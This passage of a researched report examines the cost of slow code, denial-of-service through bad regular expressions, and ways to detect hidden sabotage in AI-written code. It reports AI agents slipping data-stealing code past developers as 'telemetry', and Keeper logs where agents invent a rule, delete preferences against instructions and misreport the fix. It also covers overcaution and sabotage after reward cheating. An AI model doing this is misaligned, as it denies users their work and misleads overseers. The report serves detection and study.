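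For most companies with 50 million calls a day, $5,070 a year is trivial. It would pay for about 50 hours of a programmer's time at $100 an hour, which justifies an afternoon spent fixing the function but not a month-long investigation. The true cost may be zero, because the waste would keep about 12 virtual processors busy around the clock, and a company whose machines are mostly idle may already have that many to spare. But if traffic peaks at three times its average, the company needs about 35 spare processors at the peak.

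The cost of inefficient code can also fall on someone other than the company that wrote it. The loading fault in *Grand Theft Auto Online* ran on players' machines, so Rockstar Games paid for no extra cloud processor time.

#### Training runs

The same 20 milliseconds are expensive in a large training run, because thousands of chips may have to wait for one slow step. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists $12.355 an hour for a B200, a recent Nvidia chip for AI work, in its main US regions. A run on 10,000 of them for 30 days takes 7.2 million chip-hours, or about $89 million at that price. Suppose each training step takes 2 seconds, and badly written data-loading code makes every chip wait another 20 milliseconds. The run then takes 1% longer, which adds 7.2 hours and about $890,000. Code that doubled the length of the run would add about $89 million.

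A developer that owns its chips or has a long contract will pay a different price, and prices are also changing quickly. An hour on an older Nvidia chip, the H100, cost about $3.93 in Ohio in AWS's worked example from March 2025, and costs $5.19 in the later price list. *Amazon-Aktie* (2026), on the German financial site finanzen.net, reports a further rise of about 15% across these reservations, which would bring the cost of the 20-millisecond delay to just over $1 million. Some companies are also raising prices for ordinary servers. Sayer (2026), in *Grand prix*, reports increases of up to 87% at the French company OVHcloud. An estimate should therefore include the date of the price it uses.

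When processors are scarce, wasted processor time does more harm than its price reflects, because it also takes capacity away from other work. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers*, citing The Information, reports that AWS told its engineers in May 2026 to waste less processor time so that customers would have enough. Some engineers were waiting days for machines they used to get within hours.

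### Delay on a busy server

A function that takes 5 milliseconds longer may delay its users by much more than 5 milliseconds, because requests also have to wait for the ones ahead of them. The simplest formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, is

R = S / (1 − ρ)

R is the average response time, from a request's arrival to its completion. S is the average service time, which is how long the server works on one request. The utilisation ρ is the share of time the server is busy, and it equals λS, where λ is the number of requests that arrive per second.

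The formula follows from two facts. A new request finds L others in the system on average. It waits about S for each and then takes S itself, so R = S + LS. L also equals the arrival rate times the time each request stays, or λR. Substituting λR for L gives R = S + ρR, which rearranges to the formula.

At 60 requests a second, small changes in service time have these effects:

| Service time | Utilisation | Average response time |
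|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.60 | 25 ms |
| 12 ms | 0.72 | 43 ms |
| 15 ms | 0.90 | 150 ms |
| 16 ms | 0.96 | 400 ms |
| 17 ms | 1.02 | Grows without limit |

When a server receives 60 requests a second and handles them one at a time, slowing the code from 10 milliseconds per request to 15 makes users wait six times as long. At 17 milliseconds, the server can finish only about 59 requests a second. After an hour, more than 4,000 requests are waiting, and a new one takes over a minute.

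The same fault hardly matters on a quiet server. At 10 requests a second, raising the service time from 10 to 15 milliseconds raises the average response time from 11 to 18 milliseconds. A speed test on an otherwise idle machine is therefore a poor guide to response times at peak load. The tester has to measure the service time, S, and combine it with the real arrival rate.

The company can remove most of the delay by paying for a second server. If it splits the 60 requests evenly between the two, each has a utilisation of 0.45 and the average response time falls from 150 to 27 milliseconds. An estimate shouldn't count both the full delay and the cost of the extra server that prevents it.

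#### What the formula assumes

The formula describes one server that handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, all of them wait until they are served, and the queue has no size limit. Service times follow an *exponential distribution*, in which most are short, a few are long, and the time already spent on a request does not help predict how much remains. The result is a long-run average and holds only when ρ is below 1.

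Real services break most of these assumptions. Traffic comes in bursts, which makes delays worse. Many services have several workers that share one queue, which keeps delays low until nearly all of them are busy. The formula is good for a rough warning, but a load test on a copy of the real system is better.

The assumption about service times matters most for a hidden slow path. A more general formula, which allows any pattern of service times, gives the average wait before service as

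W = λ × m₂ / (2(1 − ρ))

where m₂ is the average of the squared service times. Suppose 999 requests in 1,000 take exactly 10 milliseconds and the other takes 5 seconds. The average service time is 15 milliseconds, as in the third row of the table, and the processor bill is the same. But squaring gives the 5-second request enormous weight, and the average response time is about 7.5 seconds instead of 150 milliseconds. Ordinary requests keep getting stuck behind a slow one. A tester who reported only the average service time would miss nearly all of the harm.

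### One request that occupies a server

The slow requests in the example above arrive by chance, but in a *denial-of-service* attack, an attacker sends them deliberately to keep a service too busy for its other users. This normally takes a lot of traffic, but it takes much less if the program contains a *superlinear* path, where the work grows faster than the size of the input.

Suppose a website runs the pairwise duplicate-finder on lists that visitors send. A list of 100,000 different six-digit numbers is about 700 kilobytes and takes 50 seconds to check at 100 million steps a second. An attacker who sends one such list every 50 seconds, or 14 kilobytes a second, can keep a worker permanently busy. With the set version, each list takes about a fiftieth of a second, so the attacker would have to send 35 megabytes a second, 2,500 times as much, to do the same.

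Exponential paths are far worse. With the earlier pattern `(a+)+`, a backtracking matcher given 40 a's and a b has 2³⁹ ways to divide the a's into groups, and it tries them all. At the same speed, this 41-character request takes about an hour and a half.

These faults occur in widely used software. Xie and colleagues cite quadratic-time faults in how Python converted text to integers and in Perl's email parsing, both listed in the public catalogue of security flaws.

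#### Time and length limits

A length limit works well against quadratic code. If the website rejects lists of more than 1,000 items, the pairwise function never takes longer than about 5 milliseconds. A length limit works badly against exponential code, because a limit low enough to stop the 41-character request would also reject most ordinary text.

A time limit works against both. In the earlier example with one 5-second request in 1,000, stopping every request after 1 second cuts the average response time from 7.5 seconds to about 0.11. The limit must be able to interrupt a calculation that is already running, because a check between requests would come too late. It will also stop some legitimate requests that need more time.

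Time limits on requests reduce exposure but don't eliminate it. If a service has eight workers and a limit of 1 second, an attacker can still occupy them all with eight slow requests a second. With a limit of a tenth of a second, the attacker needs 80 a second, which is easier to notice and block. A tester can estimate exposure by multiplying the number of requests one sender may make per second by the longest time each can run, then comparing the result with the number of workers.

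### The Cloudflare outage

On 2 July 2019, one regular expression in Cloudflare's firewall took down much of the company's service for 27 minutes. Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, and its firewall checks the visitors' requests for signs of attack. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) is the company's own account.

At 13:42 UTC a Cloudflare engineer released a small change to the firewall rules that detect cross-site scripting. The first alert came three minutes later. Processors handling web traffic reached nearly 100% use worldwide, visitors saw error pages, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. By 14:00 staff had traced the problem to the firewall and ruled out a new kind of attack, which some had first suspected. They could not log in to their control panel because it depended on a Cloudflare product that was also down. They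 switched the firewall off worldwide at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09.

The important part of the pattern was equivalent to `.*.*=.*`, which means any text twice, then an equals sign, then any text. The first `.*` initially matches the whole input, and the matcher then backtracks through the ways to split the text between the first two `.*` parts. Graham-Cumming counts 23 steps to match `x=x`, 33 for `x=xx`, 45 for `x=xxx`, and 555 with 20 x's after the equals sign. Each count equals k² + 7k + 15, where k is the number of x's after the sign, so the growth is only quadratic here, but a thousand x's would still take about a million steps. When the text has no equals sign, 20 x's take 4,067 steps.

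Ordinary web traffic was enough to trigger the problem, without anyone crafting an input, because the rule ran on so many requests. This happened even though the engineer had released the rule in a trial mode, which only records what a rule would have done and blocks nothing.

The change had passed review and the automatic tests. The tests sent the firewall a very large number of requests and checked that it blocked the right ones, but did not measure processor use. The logs also recorded no increase in the test suite's running time from the new rule. A safeguard against patterns that use too much processor time would have helped, but an engineer had removed it by mistake some weeks before, during work to reduce the firewall's processor use. Cloudflare also released firewall rules without the gradual rollout it used for its other software, so the change went worldwide within seconds.

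Afterwards Cloudflare restored the safeguard and inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules by hand. It also planned to measure each rule's speed in testing, release rules in stages, and move to a regular-expression matcher with a guaranteed bound on running time, which had been possible since Ken Thompson published a linear-time method in 1968.

### Vulnerable patterns in ChatGPT's code

Patterns with this kind of weakness may be common in model-written code. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied code from real ChatGPT conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024. They extracted 1,203 regular expressions and ran four ReDoS detection tools on them. They report a total of 354 vulnerable patterns (29.4%), which they round to about a third.

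They think the figure probably overstates how many programs are vulnerable. The tools can raise false alarms. A slow pattern also does no harm if the program never applies it to text from outsiders, if the matcher isn't susceptible, or if a time limit stops it.

The tools also disagreed widely. SafeRegex flagged 568 patterns, ReDoSHunter 268 and Revealer 16. Rescue flagged 26 and timed out on another 375; a timeout suggests a vulnerability but doesn't prove one. The total of 354 is lower than SafeRegex's count alone, so it can't be the number of patterns that at least one tool flagged.

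A tester should reduce the figure to suit the program at hand before using it. If half of the flagged patterns are truly vulnerable, and one in five of those handles outside text without any protection, about 3% of all patterns are exploitable. That is six patterns in a project with 200, and a single pattern was enough to cause the Cloudflare outage. Both fractions are guesses, which the tester can replace by checking where each flagged pattern gets its text.

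The study didn't compare ChatGPT's patterns with patterns that people wrote, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT was worse than a human programmer. About three-quarters of the conversations that included code used versions of GPT-3.5, and current models may do better. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found no conversation in which the model warned that a pattern was open to this attack, and almost no users asked about it.

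### Accidental and deliberate harm

The Cloudflare outage and the slow loading of *Grand Theft Auto Online* are evidence of how much harm accidental inefficiency can do. The examples of deliberate inefficiency in earlier sections come from a programming contest and experiments, and none slowed a service real people were using. Claude Fable 5's concealed limit reached a real product, but its effect on users is unknown.

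Someone who attacks a slow function means to cause harm, but the programmer or model that wrote the function may have made it slow by accident.

The formulas for cost and delay are the same whether the fault is accidental or deliberate. But data from accidents may not show how much harm a saboteur could do, because a saboteur can choose where to put the fault, such as in the function that runs most often or on the server closest to its limit, and knows which input triggers it.

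Only the slowdown beyond the model's honest baseline counts toward the cost of suspected sabotage. Suppose the function that wastes 20 milliseconds per call came from a model whose honest versions of it waste 12 milliseconds on average. The company still loses $5,070 a year, but the sabotage, if real, accounts for only about $2,030 of that.

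## Searching code for hidden sabotage

A model can also sabotage code without slowing it down. The program might give a wrong answer on rare inputs, skip a check it used to make, do something slightly different from what the user asked for, or send private data to an outsider. A timing test will miss most of these faults. A reviewer can start by comparing the change with the request, then run tests and scanners, and use mathematical proof for a few critical parts.

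### Comparing the change with the request

The reviewer lists what the request asked for and what the change does, then looks for a reason for each difference. If someone asked for a faster report and the change also edits the login code, the extra edit needs an explanation. So does a deleted test, a new network address, or a safety check that now runs only some of the time.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example of a weakened check. SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, raises an error when a user tries to create a point with imaginary coordinates. Because of a bug, it also raised the error for ordinary points when the user had switched off automatic evaluation. SymPy's developers corrected how the check recognised imaginary numbers. CodeStory, an AI coding tool, instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off.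 The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library now accepted imaginary coordinates in that mode.

The researchers examined patches from three AI tools that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each AI patch from the developers' patch by passing with one and failing with the other, and found that 29.6% of the AI patches behaved differently. Of the 77 they read closely, at least 22 were wrong, and 21 changed more behaviour than the developers' patches had. Nobody had told these tools to sabotage anything, so a weakened check can easily be an accident.

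A language model can do some of this comparison. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model agreed with the majority of human annotators 85.2% of the time on whether a program broke an explicit requirement. Chance alone would produce about 49% agreement, based on the published Cohen's kappa of 0.710. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

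### Properties that must always hold

A tester can often check a program's output without knowing the correct answer. A sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as the original, and decoding an encoded file must return the original file. In *property-based testing*, a tool generates many inputs and checks that the output for each one follows a rule like these.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, work out rules the code should follow, and test them. The agent produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. In NumPy, a function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers because of rounding errors. In a toolkit for Amazon's cloud, a function meant to split a collection into pieces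 kept returning the first piece, which the test revealed by putting the pieces back together. Someone could have planted either bug deliberately, and the same tests would have found it.

Two of the researchers checked 50 reports and judged 56% to be valid. The 50 came from the 80% of reports that the model scored highest, so the share of valid reports among all 984 is probably lower. Some false alarms come from plausible but incorrect rules. For example, the agent reported that a date library placed Easter on days other than Sunday, but the maintainers said this was intended because the dates came from a different calendar.

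### Random comparison with a second version

*Differential testing* is stricter than checking a property, which usually accepts some wrong answers. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that if two implementations of one specification give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them has a bug.

Suppose a company asks a model for a function that counts the hours in which a meeting room is in use. Bookings may overlap, and each shared hour should count once. The model writes:

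```python
def booked_hours(bookings):
    total = 0
    covered_until = 0
    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        start = max(start, covered_until)
        if end > start:
            total += end - start
        covered_until = end
    return total
```

The function gives the right answer for an empty list, a single booking, two separate bookings and two that overlap. It is also right when one booking lies inside another: 9 to 17 and 10 to 11 make 8 hours. But with a third booking, from 12 to 13, it returns 9. The 10 to 11 booking moved `covered_until` back from 17 to 11, so the function counted the hour from 12 to 13 twice. The last line of the loop should be `covered_until = max(covered_until, end)`.

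The tester writes a second version, as simple as possible:

```python
def booked_hours_simple(bookings):
    hours = set()
    for start, end in bookings:
        hours.update(range(start, end))
    return len(hours)
```

It is slower and uses more memory, which doesn't matter here. The tester runs both functions on random lists of three bookings. If all six start and end times are different, there are 15 equally likely ways to pair them into bookings, and the functions disagree on four of them. Ten random lists therefore have a better than 95% chance of exposing the fault. Lists of only two bookings would never expose it, however many the tester ran.

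Rarer faults need many more runs. If a fault affects 1 input in 10,000, the chance that n random inputs all miss it is 0.9999ⁿ, by the same reasoning as for the 297 clean runs in AISI's sabotage tests. A thousand inputs have only a 9.5% chance of hitting the fault, about 30,000 have a 95% chance, and 50,000 have a 99.3% chance. At a millisecond each, 50,000 runs take under a minute.

These figures hold only if the random inputs trigger the fault as often as assumed, and a saboteur can choose a trigger that random inputs almost never contain. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) also points out that random testing needs precise rules for valid inputs and a good way to generate them, which is often hard for structured data. If the generator produced bookings that end before they start, the two functions might return different results without either being wrong.

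As in a speed comparison, the suspect model should not write the second version. Asking it for several versions and trusting the majority helps against random mistakes, but if the model sabotages most of the versions in the same way, the majority answer will be the sabotaged one.

#### Comparing a program with itself

A tester who has no second version of a program for comparison can check whether similar inputs make the program behave similarly. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses this check to find backdoors in ordinary software, meaning hidden ways into a program rather than behaviours trained into a model. In its example, an attacker adds a secret password to `sudo`, a program that lets authorised users run commands as someone else. Every wrong password should lead to an error message. *ROSA* tries many wrong passwords and records the calls `sudo` makes to the operating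 system each time. The secret password stands out because `sudo` runs the command.

ROSA found all 17 backdoors in the researchers' test set, taking an hour and a half on average. It found one only after the researchers supplied more suitable starting inputs. For each backdoor, a person had to check about seven suspicious inputs, which took about two minutes each. The method suits data leaks and hidden access because these require the program to do something outside itself. The faulty booking function only returns a wrong number, so ROSA would probably miss it.

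### Scanning for known weaknesses

A static scanner such as CodeQL, which Yan and Yao used to count vulnerable programs, covers code that no test reaches, but finds only faults that match a pattern someone has already described. The mistake in the booking function would not match any such pattern. Kokkonis and colleagues tried an older scanner, Stringer, which looks for fixed pieces of text that could serve as secret passwords or commands. It was much faster than ROSA but detected only 4 of the 17 backdoors, and left a person with an average of 308 pieces of text to check.

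The main drawback of scanning is false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested language models that sort a scanner's real warnings from its false ones in a company setting. Such models only filter warnings, so they can't find anything the scanner missed. The best method was right 93–94% of the time, but its recall fell short of the 90% the company expected, so people still had to check some of the warnings. The models' explanations cut the time per warning from about 10 minutes to 3.

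### Proving a part correct

A *formal proof* covers every input the specification allows, not just the inputs someone tested. The programmer states what a function must return, and a tool checks a logical argument that the code always returns it. Languages such as Dafny support this directly.

For the booking function, the specification is that the result equals the number of hours that at least one booking covers. The proof uses two statements that must remain true after each pass through the loop:

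1. `total` is the number of hours covered by the bookings so far.
2. `covered_until` is the latest end time so far.

The bookings are sorted by start time, so every earlier booking began no later than the new one. An hour in the new booking is therefore already covered exactly when it comes before `covered_until`, so the function adds the right number of hours and the first statement still holds. The second statement fails at the line `covered_until = end`, because the new booking may end before an earlier one. The tool would reject the proof at that line without anyone having to think of an example with three bookings.

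The work of proving code correct grows quickly with the size of the program, and most software has no precise specification to prove it against. A proof covers only the properties in the specification, so a function proved to return the right number of hours might still take a thousand times too long or send the bookings to a stranger. If the suspect model also writes the specification, someone has to read it carefully, because a correct proof of a weak property, such as that the total is never negative, would be nearly useless.

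### The xz backdoor

The code that a reviewer reads or proves correct may also differ from the code that users run. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software developer, found a backdoor in xz, a compression package used by many Linux systems. Much of it was hidden in compressed files that looked like test data, although no test used them. The script that began unpacking them was complete only in the release archives, so reading the public repository would not have revealed how the attack worked.

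Freund found the xz backdoor because remote logins were using too much processor time and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. His message to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), reports that a refused login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. The extra half second came from hidden code that searched tables of function names in memory for the function that checks login keys, then replaced that function with its own. Freund had not yet worked out what the replacement did, but thought it probably gave an attacker access or a way to run code.

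The backdoor could also stay inactive during an investigation, somewhat like the patches that checked for a timer. When Freund first started the login server by hand, the slowdown disappeared, because the hidden code ran only if certain settings were present and others absent. With those settings, printing the server's help text took about 0.5 seconds, but with a debugging option switched on it took 0.01 seconds.

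The xz backdoor added only about half a second to each login, so a tester who investigated only large slowdowns would have ignored it. The case suggests that any unexplained slowdown in security software is worth investigating, however small. This check is not a reliable way to find backdoors, though, because a more efficient search through those tables might have gone unnoticed. Random testing would probably have missed the backdoor too. Kokkonis and colleagues give xz as an example of a backdoor protected by cryptography, which makes its trigger very hard to guess.

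### Developers working with a sabotaging agent

*Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) tested whether developers notice sabotage during ordinary work with an AI agent. Over 100 participants each spent about five hours on a project with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiniMax-M2.7. The agent had a hidden goal, and 94% of the developers failed to detect its sabotage.

Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, a newsletter article about the study, gives more detail. The 107 developers built an online shop in Python, in five stages that each had to pass automatic tests. The agent tried to add code that would send customers' personal data, all of it invented, to an outside address. Of 88 sessions without a monitor, 83 ended with the malicious code in the project. Of the developers, 70% had more than three years' experience, and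 86% reported a background related to security.

In another condition, a cheaper model watched the agent and warned the developer. It flagged 16 of 19 sabotage attempts, but 9 of the 16 developers who received a correct warning accepted the code anyway, which is the 56% the study reports. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 33% to 77%. The three unflagged attempts also succeeded, bringing the total to 12 of 19, or 63%. The warnings therefore helped, but much less than the monitor's detection rate would suggest.

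Six of the nine developers who ignored a correct warning had barely reviewed the code. One participant said they were used to clicking approve. Others asked a question and accepted a weak answer. In one session, the agent described the code that stole the data as "real-time internal telemetry", and the developer asked nothing more. On a five-point scale, average trust in the agents rose from 3.52 to 3.71 during the work, then fell to 2.98 when the researchers revealed the sabotage. The 11 developers who caught it started with less trust than the others.

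#### Data theft and subtle degradation

The researchers gave the agents their hidden goal, so the study measures whether people catch sabotage, not how often agents attempt it. Two of the four models refused an openly malicious instruction and complied only when the researchers described the data transfer as a harmless engineering task. The study covers only one application and one kind of attack.

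When developers approve code without reading it, the 94% figure probably applies to almost any fault that passes the tests, including a slow algorithm as well as data theft. Developers who do read the code would probably find degradation harder to spot than data theft. A list used where a set would be faster is easy to miss, but stolen data has to be sent somewhere, and an unfamiliar address in an online shop's code looks wrong once someone sees it. A company can also require approval for every new address.

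Warnings about degradation would probably also be easier to dismiss. A developer can check in a minute whether a program sends data to an unknown address, but needs a timing test to check whether it is needlessly slow. The monitor's 84% detection rate may overstate how much degraded code it would catch, since the monitors in *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* caught deliberate underperformance less reliably than planted faults.

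However, users can notice slow code when they run it, as happened with xz, while a program that steals data may otherwise work normally. A company that measures speed on realistic data could catch a slow function that its reviewers approved, so the 94% is not the chance that such a fault survives indefinitely.

### Review by people and by models

People find far more security flaws when told to look for them. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a code change with two planted flaws. One put personal data into a log, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method. Adding a checklist to the instruction to focus on security did not improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored the checklist to the flaws.

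*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment with 146 people. Reviewers found SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query, much more often than they found a more unusual flaw, a missing check for negative amounts. The researchers then told those who had missed a flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, but 60 people still didn't find it.

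AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces a benchmark of vulnerable programs and safe ones that look vulnerable, and tests 12 models on it with a plain prompt and with one that asks for proof that an attack would work. Quesma, a software company, ran a harder test on compiled programs without the source code. The table gives selected results from these studies.

| Reviewer | Task | Found | False positive rate |
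|---|---|---|---|
| People, no security instruction | Personal data in a log | 3% | Not measured |
| People, told to focus on security | The same | 46% | Not measured |
| People, no security instruction | Outdated password protection | 21% | Not measured |
| People, told to focus on security | The same | 61% | Not measured |
| People, no security instruction | SQL injection | 65% | Not measured |
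| People, no security instruction | Unchecked negative amount | 21% | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | AWS benchmark | 94.8% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked for proof | AWS benchmark | 83.2% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | AWS benchmark | 98.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4, asked for proof | AWS benchmark | 66.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, highest effort | Backdoors in compiled programs | 46% | 0% |
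| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Backdoors in compiled programs | 49% | 17% |

The models' higher detection rates don't show that they are better than human reviewers. GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt found nearly every vulnerability largely because it labeled most programs vulnerable, including four-fifths of the safe ones. The human reviewers never received a version without a flaw, so they have no comparable false positive rate. They also reviewed longer changes, and some did not know that the review was about security.

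No combination of model and prompt kept both error rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for practical use. But the AWS figures may also understate how well models can detect sabotage, because AWS kept only samples that frontier models found difficult and required the models to answer in one pass without running anything. A model that could run code to check for sabotage might do better.

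Quesma's zero false positives come from a small test: *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* has only 33 tasks, and not all of them use clean programs. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) report a much worse average across all the models in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, with models claiming to find a problem in clean programs 28% of the time. They think a practical tool would need a rate below 0.001%, because almost all software is clean.

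Models can also find sabotaged code but treat it as legitimate, much as the developers accepted the story about telemetry. Grabowski and colleagues added a few lines to a network program so that it would run any command an outsider sent. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact function and identified that it ran commands, but classified this as a normal feature of the program without checking where the commands came from.

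Models are worse at finding faults in real code changes than in synthetic ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scored five models with F1, which combines the share of faults found with the share of reports that are correct. The score was 0.847 on synthetic changes and 0.066 on real ones. A model would score 0.066 if it found 6.6% of the faults and 6.6% of its reports were correct. The models also missed nearly all cases of two common database faults, one of which is sending a separate query for each item in a list instead of one query for the whole list. These faults mainly make a program slow, so having a model review the code is a poor substitute for timing the program.

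Finding a fault is also only useful if someone fixes it. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), models from different companies reviewed and revised code for 12 software problems. Four of the 40 completed attempts passed the hidden tests after the review, and all four had already passed before it. The experiment was very small, and its tests could not show whether the review had improved the code in other ways.

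Human reviewers and models suggest different improvements to code, which is a good reason to use both. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested for 179 code changes. It also made many other suggestions, about 40% of which were worthwhile.

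## Deciding whether a fault was deliberate

In the last week of November 2026, developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work, especially their machine-learning research. Anthropic accepted that Claude makes mistakes but denied that they are deliberate. Pietro Schirano, a developer and former Anthropic contractor, set off the dispute on 24 November by claiming on X that Claude models try to sabotage such research at every stage. His post had nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Other developers then published comparisons, audits and logs, which give outsiders more evidence to judge.

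### The pixel-art comparison

A pixel artist who posts as Astropulse compared two image models trained on his work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), the model that Claude helped build still drew broken sprites (the small images used in games) after 24,000 training steps, while the one he built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon drew clean sprites after 4,000. All the tests had passed, but he said that Claude had built something different from what it described, slowed his training runs, and given the model too few high-resolution examples.

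The comparison was uncontrolled. A training step is one adjustment of the model's weights, and how much it improves the model depends on the model's size and the number of images used in each step. Arbus, speaking for Anthropic, replied that the Neon session "was started on top of Claude". If so, Neon began with Claude's code and evidence of what had gone wrong. Claude might also have done better on a second attempt. Neon's success would still suggest that Claude's code had fixable faults, but it gives no reason to think that Claude put them there on purpose.

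To compare the models fairly, Astropulse would have to give each one a copy of the project as it was before either model changed it, provide the same instructions and computing time, and run each model several times.

He later said Neon had audited his other projects, and that removing Claude's changes made *inference* (running a trained model) 1.6 times faster. This would be easy to check if he published both versions. But speed differences of that size are common in honest code. In the translation study by Gong and colleagues, nearly a quarter of the correct programs took more than twice as long as the best one or used far more memory. Removing code can also make a program faster by taking out checks it needs.

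### The Keeper logs

The most detailed evidence came from Keeper, a dating company. Its chief executive, Jake Kozloski, posted a code change that lists Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author, along with a timeline taken from Claude's work logs, staff messages and the code's history. He also accused Claude of sabotaging a model that estimates members' IQ, but Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that he had not released the logs for that case.

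Freedom Bunker gives the fullest timeline. Its article is unsympathetic to Anthropic and relies on what Keeper chose to publish, in a summary that Neon wrote. On 15 October an engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks that members had listed, including skin tone. On 20 October Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep each one unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. About an hour later, one of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside by default. Half an hour after that, another helper added skin tone to the traits set aside.

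On 22 October, Claude told the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Its review agent said a human should decide. The agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems".

Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code threw out a whole preference if any part mentioned skin tone, so if a member asked for light skin and blue eyes, it discarded the request for blue eyes too.

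These logs are much better evidence than the pixel-art comparison. They record an instruction, an agreement to follow it, and code that breaks it, so the code was wrong whatever the reason. An agent clearly meant to delete the preferences, but it is less clear that any agent meant to defy Keeper and hide it. Several agents shared the work, and the one that made the deletion may never have seen the lead's instruction. The rule that deleted these preferences also deleted preferences for features that Keeper's model didn't track, such as freckles, which looks more like clumsy programming than ideology.

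The evidence of concealment is mixed. Kozloski said that Claude acted "silently". Crémieux, one of two people he invited to check the logs, objected that Claude had told the engineer on 22 October that the fix dropped those preferences, and that this was also mentioned in one line of the summary sent for code review. Kozloski replied that no human reads every line at a company that ships about a million a week, and that nobody had asked for the rule.

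The most suspicious entry is from 19 November, when Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was in. Eleven minutes later, it noted that one in seven of the members it had sampled had no usable preferences about looks. Because the note came after the draft, it doesn't prove that Claude knew the draft was false when writing it. What Claude did with the draft after writing the note would be better evidence.

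### An auditor told to look for sabotage

Kozloski found the fault by asking Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged Keeper's code. That question is leading, and an auditor can find something that looks suspicious in almost any large project. People can check the Keeper logs without trusting Neon's opinion, but Neon's verdict that the IQ model was "intentionally sabotaged" is very weak evidence without the logs.

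Other developers ran audits with the same weakness. One who posts as Wappy asked Neon to find where Claude Opus had added "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense" over 40 days of work. Neon classified 142 of 413 code changes (34%) as "security theater". Nobody asked it the same question about code written by a person or by Neon itself, so the 34% has no baseline. A mobile game developer, Youssof Al Toukhi, blamed Claude for 58 unwanted policies in his game, but his own audit traced only about 40 of them to AI agents. The rest came from his teammates or from default settings that nobody had built yet.

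A better audit would hide who wrote each change. The developer could mix Claude's changes with similar ones from people and other models, remove names and dates, and ask the auditor to list faults without mentioning sabotage. If the auditor finds serious faults in 34% of Claude's changes and 31% of everyone else's, Claude's fault rate is unremarkable.

### Anthropic's explanation

Arbus answered the accusations in a post on 27 November, writing that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). He said some of the reports looked like *overcaution*, in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. He added that users can ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and that Anthropic was trying to reduce the problem in future models.

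Overcaution fits the Keeper timeline well. A helper agent made up a rule, other agents enforced it, and on 20 November yet another agent applied it to a new task. Overcaution also fits part of Wappy's complaint, which was that Claude limited the length of the model's input and output, and later Claude sessions treated those limits as fixed. It explains the pixel-art complaint less well, unless Claude had also given itself a rule about image size or computing time.

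Arbus's denial covers only how Anthropic trained Claude, so it could be true even if Claude had sabotaged someone's work. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did not train their model to sabotage anything, but after it learned to cheat, it sabotaged their research code in 12% of runs. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the answer, and it was less credible than usual because of the limits it had hidden in Fable 5. Guillaume Verdon, a technologist who posts as Beff Jezos, asked Anthropic for independent tests instead.

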